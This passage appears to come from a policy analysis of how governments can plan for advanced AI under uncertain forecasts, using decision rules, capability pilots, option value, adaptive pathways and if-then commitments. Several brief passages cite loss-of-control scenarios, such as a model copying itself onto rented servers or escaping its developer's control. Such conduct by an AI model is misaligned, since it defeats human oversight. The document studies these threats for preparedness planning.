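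The official therefore only has to decide whether the chance is above or below roughly 40%. The AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65% for AI that outdoes top experts before 2028 includes 40%, so it doesn't settle the question, even for an official who assumes that such AI would replace office workers at once. An official who trusts the expert panel, with its middle date of 2050, would put the chance of the fast future well below 40% and build the shared capability, or wait.

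Minimax regret can rule out waiting even when waiting loses the least on average. If the fast future has a 10% chance, waiting loses less on average than the shared capability once the slow future's chance exceeds 72%. Minimax regret would still reject waiting if the fast future had a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the regret of 80 stays the same however unlikely that future is. Lempert and colleagues point out that Savage himself listed such faults. In a committee, one member who insists on an extreme future has as much influence as everyone else combined, and members can change the result by lying about how seriously they take a future. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to find where plans fail, and leave the final judgement to the decision-makers.

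### When an option nobody wants changes the choice

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose an adviser adds an emergency programme in which the state hires displaced workers directly. It would lose 70 in the slow future, 60 in the steady one and 10 in the fast one. Its largest regret is 70, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the fast future from 20 to 10, which raises the largest regret of the shared capability from 35 to 45. The largest regret of full preparation is still 40, because it comes from the slow future. Under the rule, the ministry should now switch from the shared capability to full preparation for the fast future, although the losses from both are unchanged.

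The minimax regret rule breaks a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Breaking the principle also gives advisers a way to cheat. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one future can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. An adviser could do this even for waiting in the ministry's table, by adding a gamble that would bring an enormous gain in the slow future and ruin in the other two. All the original options would then have large regrets in the slow future, and waiting would have the smallest of them.

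Writing in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski does not think Chernoff's argument is a sound reason to abandon minimax regret. He notes that Chernoff offered little more than a short statement of his intuition. A decision-maker who uses minimax regret can still generally follow a principle that theorists agree on, which is never to choose an option if another is at least as good in every future and better in some.

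The problem is also limited to new options that are the best in some future, because only those change the regrets of the others. Adding a poor version of the retraining scheme would not affect them. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a version of minimax regret from a condition of this kind, under which options that are never strictly the best cannot alter the choice. The emergency programme therefore has some relevance, because it shows that the fast future could go better than the ministry had thought. It belongs on the list only if the state could really hire that many people. A ministry can guard against the problem by removing options it could not carry out and fixing its list before anyone calculates regrets.

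If an official gives every future the same weight, the answer depends on how the futures are listed. With three futures, the shared capability loses about 27 on average and full preparation about 32. If the official then splits the fast future in two, according to whether an American or a Chinese company is ahead, two of the four futures are fast. Even if the losses are the same in both, the average loss rises to about 34 for the shared capability and falls to about 29 for full preparation, which becomes the better choice. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) illustrates the same flaw with an investor who changes an investment after learning there is no life on Mars.

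That review favours the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. In the table, an official who gave the worst result less than 18% of the weight would wait, one who gave it between 18 and 40% would build the shared capability, and one who gave it more would prepare fully. The criterion gives consistent answers, but the official has to choose a degree of pessimism instead of a probability, and ministers may find that no easier to agree on.

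### Planning by capability

A government can also list the capabilities it would need in each of many possible crises and look for those that recur. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented servers. Without knowing how likely that is, officials can work out who would notice if it happened today, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power the government could use to make the servers' owner shut the model down.

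Mengesha and colleagues piloted this for AI in August 2026. They covered four classes of threat: biological attacks that use AI, cyberattacks that use AI, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers, giving eight combinations, and looked for a published scenario to fit each one. For loss of control, they asked whether few or many people had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. They aimed to include a wide variety of crises, even unlikely ones, so that whichever danger was in the news didn't dominate the list. The design calls for 32 scenarios, although the paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

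The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a system already in use. They had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, they judged whether the government would need the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it during the crisis, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and the harm it would do to others on three-point scales. Because governments want different things from preparation, the researchers applied five rules to the same ratings and calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability passed.

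| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a crisis that threatens humanity's existence |

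Two coordination capabilities, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues think that if this result holds, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. They suggest that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check in advance which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they could call on. Both would cost little. Governments built such networks during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, but the networks would have been more useful if they had existed beforehand.

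Four of the five rules accept a capability that helps only partly, so the agreement between the rules is less impressive than it sounds. The decisive-only rule changed the order completely. Under it, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help somewhat in most crises but resolve few of them.

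A government that bought only the most widely useful capabilities would be slightly better off in almost every crisis, but could still fail completely in those loss-of-control crises that require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that only the most extreme crises required and found a single family, the ability to contain computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. If the ratings are right, a government could therefore add cover for the worst cases by buying a short list of additional capabilities.

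Their "no-regret" rule is also weaker than the term suggests. Every scenario in their collection is a crisis, so none resembles the slow column of the ministry's table, in which the shared capability loses 10 and waiting loses nothing. They did not estimate what the capabilities would cost either. A capability could pass in every scenario and still waste money if none of the crises happened. When they compared the collection with the five GO-Science scenarios, they judged that each crisis could occur in at least two of the five, but that only 14% of the crises fitted Slow Burn. An official who expects progress to slow would find little in the pilot to justify spending.

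Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. Even when the scenarios are unweighted, the mix of scenarios acts as a weighting, as splitting the fast future did in the ministry's table, and another team would have collected a different mix. The ratings cover what a government would need, not what any particular government already has. They are too coarse to use for dividing a budget and give no guidance on when to buy. Rating all 65 capabilities with several experts would take thousands of judgements from the few people who understand both AI and emergency planning.

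### Reducing vulnerability whatever the cause

Governments can build resilience by planning for the failure of important systems, whatever the cause. A finance ministry cannot predict how often criminals using AI will break into government computers, but it can find out what would happen if the pension payment system stopped for a month. A backup way of paying pensions, for example, would work equally well after a cyberattack, a fire or a bad software update.

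*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, presents a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The usual way to manage a risk is to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Both are hard to estimate for many AI risks because the history is short, the systems change quickly, and tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use. The guide therefore recommends that governments reduce vulnerabilities, keep harm from spreading and preserve their ability to adapt as they learn more.

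A finance ministry could start by broadening the tax base, because a government that raises most of its revenue from wages is vulnerable to anything that destroys jobs, whether AI, a pandemic or a trade war. It could also agree with banks on how to treat people who lose their jobs and miss mortgage payments, so that layoffs do not cause a banking crisis. Finally, it could obtain the power to change benefit rates within weeks instead of waiting for the next budget.

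Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observed that many efforts to manage AI risks focused on which dangerous capabilities developers built and how they released them. They proposed that society also learn to adapt to those capabilities once they exist, and argued that getting better at this would make society more resilient. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies similar reasoning to public bodies that use AI, recommending rules that remain workable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and that officials revise every three to six months. Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested.

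Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and want resilience at the centre of AI policy. They expect AI to transform society, but at the pace of people and organisations, which they think will change more slowly than the technology. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. They were announcing a new research organisation with this agenda, so they have an interest in the claim.

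Some supporters of resilience also see it as an alternative to stronger measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to a writer who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies may release. The essay describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and proposes ways to build resilience without them, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.

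A government that builds resilience must still choose which vulnerabilities to fix, because it cannot fix them all. A measure intended to work against every cause may also fail against some. Britain's influenza planners could have discovered this by searching for a disease that their plan could not handle, as Lempert and colleagues searched for futures in which No Increase would fail. The finance ministry should test its benefits office in the same way. An office that can pay a million people within weeks would help after mass layoffs, but not if the attack that closed the factories had also shut down the banks.

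The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of where resilience is likely to help most. The gap between what the crises required and what a competent government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological attacks, where existing institutions could handle part of the response. It was 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Better backups and stocks of protective equipment in hospitals are plausible defences against hackers and new diseases. It is much harder to say what a hospital or a finance ministry should do to become resilient to an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

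If organisations are slow to adopt AI, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, governments have longer to prepare for its effects on jobs. But hospitals, tax offices and electricity companies may be just as slow to build their defences against cyberattacks. A criminal group can start using a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need two years to replace the computers that the group is attacking.

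## Building general capacity now and deciding later

Winter and Bullock point out that much of what a government needs before it can regulate advanced AI takes years to put in place, including scarce experts, secure testing and flexible legal powers. This is true whether or not the government knows yet what to regulate. They recommend that governments start on these now, avoid heavy regulation in the meantime, and decide what to regulate when they know more. They call this strategy radical optionality. It commits a government to little beyond being able to choose later, unlike the robust policies that Lempert and colleagues look for, which commit it to a course of action today.

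Winter and Bullock's case starts from four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. The second is that nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what harm it might cause or how best to govern it. The third is that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have military as well as civilian uses. The fourth is that building the institutions for this oversight takes years. An online preview of the essay includes a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The argument works without it, because an official who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

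The argument depends most on the assumption about lead times. If a ministry could assemble a good regulator in three months, it could wait until the dangers were clear. The argument also requires officials to learn enough, early enough, to choose better than they would today, a condition missing from both lists.

Winter and Bullock call their approach "radical" because they think governments should be willing to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into keeping their options open. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, they argue, a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify it many times over. This repeats the asymmetry argument, which still doesn't help a ministry with staff for only one office decide which one to open.

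### What to build

Most of Winter and Bullock's measures give officials information. Reporting rules have companies tell a government agency about their models in confidence, while transparency rules have them publish information that academics and rival companies can check. Winter and Bullock want both, since confidential reports can include trade secrets and published ones bring in outside reviewers. To show how little reporting burdens companies, they cite a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the affected companies objected to the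 basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details.

Whistleblower protection helps governments learn what companies leave out of their reports. Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may not break any law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal and could have done serious harm. California's newer AI law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage them. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone who tells the right agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

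Officials also need definitions that they can update. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The final run is only part of the cost of developing a model, but the gap is still large. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, legislators would have needed a new act to change the figure, whereas an agency in charge of the definition could have changed it by regulation. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency write the definition, although they admit that this gives officials power over an important question with less democratic control. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update a good deal, but it fixes the rule that its duties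 apply to models and not to companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow.

The remaining measures include government testing of models, funding for independent testers, and voluntary security standards that AI companies would have to meet to win government contracts. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would start by writing CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law and giving it more money and a wider mandate.

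They claim that all this would place only a negligible burden on companies. That is plausible for the reporting rule, but nobody has measured the costs, and their evidence is a count of emails and the absence of protest. They concede that audits, which they would add later, are a heavier burden, and that onerous reporting rules would harm innovation. The European code of practice already requires a detailed safety framework and a separate report on each model. The burden will therefore stay negligible only if officials keep the rules as light as the designers intended.

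A finance ministry in a mid-sized country would have to adapt the list, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Winter and Bullock expect even the EU to learn much less about the most advanced models than the United States can. The ministry could ask allied testing bodies for their results. It could also acquire the power to ask its own banks and large employers which AI systems they use and for what.

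Sarma and colleagues reach a similar list in a different way, by asking which investments would keep their value if transformative AI came in 2030, in 2050, or through some technology quite unlike today's. They name technical staff, monitoring and testing, as well as forums for international coordination. These would still be useful if the technology changed, because none of them depends on one design of AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish them from policies that make sense only on one timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years or a wait-and-see approach to jobs. They ask officials to be open about which timeline such a policy assumes.

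### Planning for the forecast to fail

The US Defense Department designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs destroyed many of them. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011), then chairman of the Center for a New American Security, argued that the department designs equipment from long-range predictions that consistently turn out wrong, and that it should "prepare to be unprepared".

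Danzig thinks dates are harder to predict than events. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Investors who foresaw the collapse of American house prices in the 2000s suffered because they could not tell when it would come. If he is right, a government should trust forecasts of what AI will do somewhat more than forecasts of the year it will do it.

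Danzig recommends making some decisions faster and others later. Both shorten the time between a decision and its use, so nobody has to predict as far ahead. For example, soldiers in Iraq needed vehicles that could survive buried bombs, which caused between 50 and 80% of American deaths there from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005 at the latest, but the Pentagon did not act on the request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007, more than two years after it came. Commanders had reasons to hesitate, since the new vehicles tipped over more easily and the armed services hoped that wars of that kind would soon be over. Danzig criticises how long it took to settle these objections, not the objections themselves, and proposes a second, rapid purchasing process that the defence secretary could switch on in an emergency.

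He would delay decisions about details such as a weapon's software, which planners usually fix years before delivery. He would also have the department buy equipment that soldiers can adapt, design more of it for a short service life, make factories able to switch products quickly, and keep competing designs going even if that looks wasteful.

Danzig's other example is the American systems for detecting a biological attack. They look for a short list of known pathogens, but an attacker can now modify a pathogen or make a new one. A government team that tests AI models only for a list of known dangers has the same gap, and would be more useful if its staff spent part of their time looking for abilities that nobody had thought to list.

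### What it is worth to decide later

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. The owner can leave it alone and develop it later, but cannot undo development. If better information is on the way, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Even an owner who cares only about the average result, and not about risk, should count this value. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. Others later applied the idea to companies, which should invest irreversibly in a factory only when the expected return exceeds the cost by a good margin. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares the land and company versions.

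Suppose the finance ministry is considering a rule that banks must keep enough trained staff to run payments without AI. The rule would cost banks and their customers €30 million. The ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the banks' AI systems share a hidden fault, in which case the rule would prevent €100 million of losses. Enacting the rule now would prevent €20 million of losses on average, €10 million less than it costs. If the ministry could first find out whether the fault exists, it would enact the rule only if it does. That means a 20% chance of a €70 million gain, which is worth €14 million on average. The office it would need to test the banks' systems costs €5 million now, so deciding later is worth €9 million on average.

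The office is worth having over a wide range of probabilities.

| Chance of the fault | Enacting the rule now (€m) | Funding the office and deciding later (€m) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −25 | −1.5 | Do neither |
| 20% | −10 | 9 | Fund the office |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | Fund the office |
| 90% | 60 | 58 | Enact now |

The main attraction of building capacity when forecasts diverge is that officials can support it without agreeing on the forecast. The office is the best choice when the chance that the ministry will need the rule is between about 7% and 83%. Below that range, the office costs more than it brings in. Above it, the ministry is so likely to need the rule that paying to find out is a waste. An official who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 80% would disagree about the rule, but both should vote for the office.

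The office has this value only if the ministry acts on its findings. At a 20% chance of the fault, the government has to enact the rule in at least 36% of the cases where the office finds the fault for the office to break even, because 36% of €14 million is €5 million. The rule also has to arrive in time. If drafting takes so long that the rule prevents only €55 million of the €100 million, the office just breaks even. It also just breaks even if the government acts on half the warnings and the rule comes late enough to prevent only €80 million.

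Delay also gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. If further information can resolve it, the size of the gain is an empirical question. Testing a bank's software for a fault is feasible, but an office that has to discover whether AI will cause mass unemployment in the 2030s may know little more after three years than it did at the start.

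Acting early sometimes keeps more options open than waiting. A government that limits pollution now can relax the limit if later generations turn out not to care much about the ecosystem, but it cannot restore an ecosystem that pollution has destroyed. In some AI decisions, too, the irreversible step is what happens if nobody acts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a foreign intelligence service has stolen them, no later rule will bring them back. Winter and Bullock apply this reasoning to theft and want governments to set security standards soon.

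Winter and Bullock also apply the same reasoning to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium, which in its first form would have stopped states from enforcing laws about AI for ten years. Winter and Bullock thought the moratorium a mistake, partly because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would have found it hard to reverse. They would let Congress override a state's rule once Congress has decided how to handle the same problem nationally.

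### Fixing later decisions in advance

A government that defers a decision may defer it again. It can guard against this by writing down in advance what it will do and when. Planners of flood defences and water supplies have developed the most detailed way of doing this, and *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods into one.

One of the two, adaptation pathways, starts from the point when an action stops being good enough, such as the sea level at which a flood wall no longer meets the safety standard. Haasnoot and colleagues call this a tipping point. Its date depends on the scenario and needs to be only roughly right, for example 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. The planners then draw a map, similar to a metro map, of the actions available at each tipping point. In one example, the current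 policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and the government has four alternatives. Two would work for the next hundred years in every scenario. The third would stop meeting the targets after about another five years, and the fourth would work in all but one scenario. A government might still choose the third if it is cheap and the government will learn something useful in those five years, as long as it knows that it will have to pay for another change.

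The planners tie each step to a condition rather than a year, which helps particularly when a forecast gets the timing wrong. If the sea rises twice as fast as they expected, they take the same steps earlier.

Signposts and triggers come from the other method, adaptive policymaking. The government starts a basic plan, adds protection against its likely weaknesses, and then watches the signposts. When one reaches its trigger value, officials may make a small adjustment that leaves the plan intact, correct the plan, take advantage of an opportunity, or start the planning again because its main assumptions have failed. For AI, starting again probably matters most. Sarma and colleagues say a government should revise plans built on a long timeline if, for example, AI systems independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or AI automates more than half of AI research.

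Haasnoot and colleagues demonstrated the combined method on water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, and concluded only that it deserved further testing. They quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and that even watching one plan for years proves little unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

### The Thames Barrier

London's flood defences show how such a plan works over time. The British government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100, but the agency can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Every five years, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the sea level, the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes at risk and several other indicators,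 and every ten years they update the plan. The 2021 review found that the sea had been rising faster in recent decades and that the defences were wearing out more quickly.

According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, officials then brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from tidal surges, from 2065 to 2050. They also moved the decision on replacing the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, because the replacement has to be working by 2070 and needs time for planning, approval and construction. In 2012 the two best options had seemed to be upgrading the Barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. Officials did not commit to either, so when a later economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, the agency could keep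 them all open, including a barrier further downstream.

The agency also learned that it had underestimated how long its own planning would take. Officials had expected to need five years to plan the upgrades downstream of the Barrier, and they now expect to need between 10 and 15. The deadline for the upgrades is still 2040, so the longer planning time alone means that planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of as late as 2035. A government that plans to decide later about AI should expect to underestimate how long hiring and legislation will take.

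In other respects the Thames is an easy case, because sea level changes slowly and engineers know what a barrier is for. Officials watching AI have to decide which quantity matters. A finance ministry that used only capability as its signpost would open its retraining scheme in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the two GO-Science scenarios with the same capability but very different unemployment.

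Sarma and colleagues recommend different signposts for different policies. Safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow observed layoffs and wages, as long as the government builds the means to deliver it first, because unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work. Support for research should not wait for any signpost, since stopping and starting it wastes money.

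### If-then commitments for AI

AI developers use a narrower form of this idea called if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky argued for in 2024. A developer promises that if its tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards stop ordinary users from getting that help. The developer has to specify the ability, the test that detects it, the safeguard, who decides, and what happens if the safeguard is not ready. People who disagree about when a model will acquire the ability can still agree on what to do if it does.

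In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds most of these elements in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company has defined capability levels that call for stronger protection, promised to halt work or withhold a model if that protection is missing, and named the people who decide. Mengesha criticizes the policies for each covering only one company and one hazard at a time. None covers a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have made proposals about transparency and coordination. Under one of Anthropic's, a developer could lower its safeguards if another had passed the same threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the right kind of conditional, public commitment, but notes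 that it loosens the company's promise.

A competing company has an understandable reason to want such a clause, and a government can remove that reason by binding all the companies at once. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend putting if-then rules in law, so that a requirement applies only after a stated condition is met. They point out that companies with shared voluntary standards cannot force a company that breaks them to comply.

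Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of such plans. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with a good plan might become eligible for public contracts, and one that had posted a bond would lose it if it failed to act when its trigger came. Nobody has tried this, and companies resist publishing exact triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. But experiments on cooperation against climate disaster give some reason to want exact triggers. Players who did not know the threshold for disaster contributed too little to avoid it, even though they preferred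 to cooperate.

Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of triggers that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any of this. Sarma and colleagues say this is partly because it is hard to choose a threshold in advance and to agree on what crossing it means. They would use indicators to organise regular reassessment, without committing the government to a response.

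In the ministry's example, suppose that ministers who were free to choose would enact the bank rule in only half the cases where the office found a fault. The office would then be worth €2 million after its cost. With an automatic trigger, the rule would always come into force when the fault existed, but it might also come into force by mistake, at a cost of €30 million each time. The automatic version is better if it goes off by mistake in fewer than about 29% of the cases where there is no fault. Testers checking for a software fault could probably stay below that rate, but a trigger based on a signpost such as a fall in vacancies for junior accountants might not, because an ordinary recession would also cause one. A government could also use the trigger to force a decision, by requiring the minister either to enact the rule or to explain to parliament within 60 days why not.

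### How an option loses its value

An office set up for a future danger may shrink before the danger arrives. Mengesha warns that monitoring systems without continuous investment decay into periodic check-ins, which give no early warning. The reporting rule that Winter and Bullock praise rested on emergency production powers and a presidential order, and officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order. A statute would have been harder to remove. An office that survives also keeps costing money. If the ministry's testing office cost €1 million a year instead of €5 million once, fourteen years of waiting would use up the €14 million that it was worth.

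Regular work is the best protection against decay. Winter and Bullock want agencies to collect reports on today's models partly so that staff learn to handle sensitive information before that skill becomes vital. The Thames plan has its staff complete a review every five years. Danzig describes a different Cold War solution, in which commercial airlines flew their own aircraft and the military could call on them in a war. Winter and Bullock also propose a reserve corps of private-sector experts, who would similarly keep their skills up to date in their ordinary jobs. But some of those jobs would be at the companies the government needed them to assess.

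Libertarians worry that a government with new regulatory powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) restates this argument and admits that he cannot rule out abuse. He and Winter reply that most of their measures only collect information or improve staffing, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. Because of the danger of abuse, they leave wider emergency powers off their list. In April 2026 they pointed to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic, because of a position the company had taken in contract negotiations. Yet they accept that a government might need such powers in a real emergency, for instance to make a company change a dangerous model.

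Leaving out emergency powers makes the strategy safer but less useful, because an office that discovers a fault is little help if no minister can act on it in time. A ministry could partly solve this by drafting an emergency bill with limits and an expiry date, and agreeing it with the opposition without passing it. That would shorten the lead time without giving anyone new powers until parliament voted for them. Winter and Bullock also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that will carry out illegal orders.

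Ministers may also have an option and never use it. The Pentagon had the legal authority and the technology to order better-protected vehicles in 2005, but did not. In 1976 the president's advisers asked "why decide twice?" about swine flu, and a busy government will ask the same about AI. The 36% in the example can be compared with how often governments have acted on past warnings.

Delay can also remove the choice. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a blog post, points out that waiting often reduces the benefit of an action gradually and sometimes means losing the chance to act. The Environment Agency therefore sets a deadline as well as watching its indicators. It will decide about the Barrier by 2040 even if the evidence is still unclear, because after that it could not finish in time. A ministry can do the same for AI only if it has some idea of when the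 danger will come. Sarma and colleagues concede that if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence they are waiting for exists. If the banks' systems are going to fail in 2028 and the testing office would not be fully staffed until 2030, the ministry cannot build capacity first and decide later. It has to use the forecast it already has to choose between doing nothing and enacting a rule that loses €10 million on average.

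## Preparing only for consequences that can be observed early

A finance ministry that cannot finish its testing office in time could also refuse to act on the forecast at all. Preparing only for what can be observed early is the most sparing of the four views. It can be read strictly or moderately, and the two readings lead to quite different budgets.

Taken strictly, this approach has a government act only after it sees a consequence. The ministry would open its retraining scheme only once accountants had lost their jobs, so it would never spend money preparing for layoffs that did not happen. Waiting is sensible for slow harms that a government can repair. If AI makes office software more expensive, the ministry can raise departments' budgets the following year with little lost. But waiting for an engineered virus to appear would be reckless, because the first observable sign would be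 people falling ill.

On the moderate reading, a government prepares ahead only for consequences whose first signs will be visible in time to guide the preparation. For each possible consequence of AI, an official would ask what people would notice first, and how long before the worst of it. Vacancies would probably fall and benefit claims rise before mass unemployment, so the ministry can repair its benefits system now and decide later how much to pay out. This is close to Winter and Bullock's strategy, but they would spend heavily on a measure with only a 5% chance of helping, while an official who follows the moderate reading has to be able to name the early sign.

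### Ball's higher standard for public decisions

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, set out a version of the moderate reading in *How I Approach AI Policy*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank where he worked, announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) that he would join OpenAI that July. He now works for a company that AI laws regulate, though he wrote the essay ten months before the move.

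Ball separates today's language models from possible later systems that could pursue a goal over long periods and keep learning from experience. He thinks existing laws and institutions can adapt to today's models, with difficulty, but that the later systems might force governments to rethink almost everything. He guesses that someone will first build them between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be very surprised if it happened much sooner, and would not be surprised at all if it happened much later.

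He sometimes lets this guess affect his personal decisions. But advice on public policy could affect millions of people, so he wants "meaningfully higher confidence" in a prediction before he recommends anything with real costs. He also considers regulation path-dependent, because early choices constrain later ones. Every law fixes in place the assumptions people made when it was written, and he expects more of these to turn out wrong in AI than elsewhere.

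The bank rule from the ministry's example shows how lock-in raises the confidence needed to act. The rule costs €30 million and prevents €100 million of losses if the hidden fault exists, so it is worth enacting when the chance of a fault is above 30%. If parliament would be slow to repeal an unnecessary rule, and the delay would cost the banks another €30 million, the chance has to be above about 46%. Officials should ask for more extra confidence the harder a rule is to undo, so Ball's standard should be much lower for a pilot project than for a statute.

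Ball thinks many measures are useful given what today's models can do, no matter when more powerful systems arrive or what they look like, and he meant the Action Plan as a list of such measures. Critics called it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices. Ball answered that "no regrets" is exactly the right posture for now, because nobody yet knows what problems the later systems would cause. He also wants people to imagine the institutions those systems might require and lay foundations for them.

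The critics have a point about ministries with few staff. A measure can be worthwhile in every future and still be the wrong choice if the staff who carry it out could instead have prevented a disaster in one of them.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Ball had already applied his standard to two Californian bills. One was SB 1047, with its $100 million threshold. The bill would have required developers of the models it covered to set up governance programmes before training, according to a 2024 analysis by a California Assembly committee. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, explains in *AI Safety Newsletter #42* that developers would also have had to test the models for hazardous capabilities and reduce catastrophic risks. Large companies would have been liable for catastrophic harm their models caused, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety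 bill might stand a chance*.

Ball suspected at the time that models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he opposed the bill because he wasn't confident enough about when or in what form. He publicly committed to reconsidering if models learned to reflect on a problem, catch their own mistakes and go back, which they could not yet do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason in this way. After trying it for a few weeks, Ball concluded that models now had this ability, and a year later he supported SB 53.

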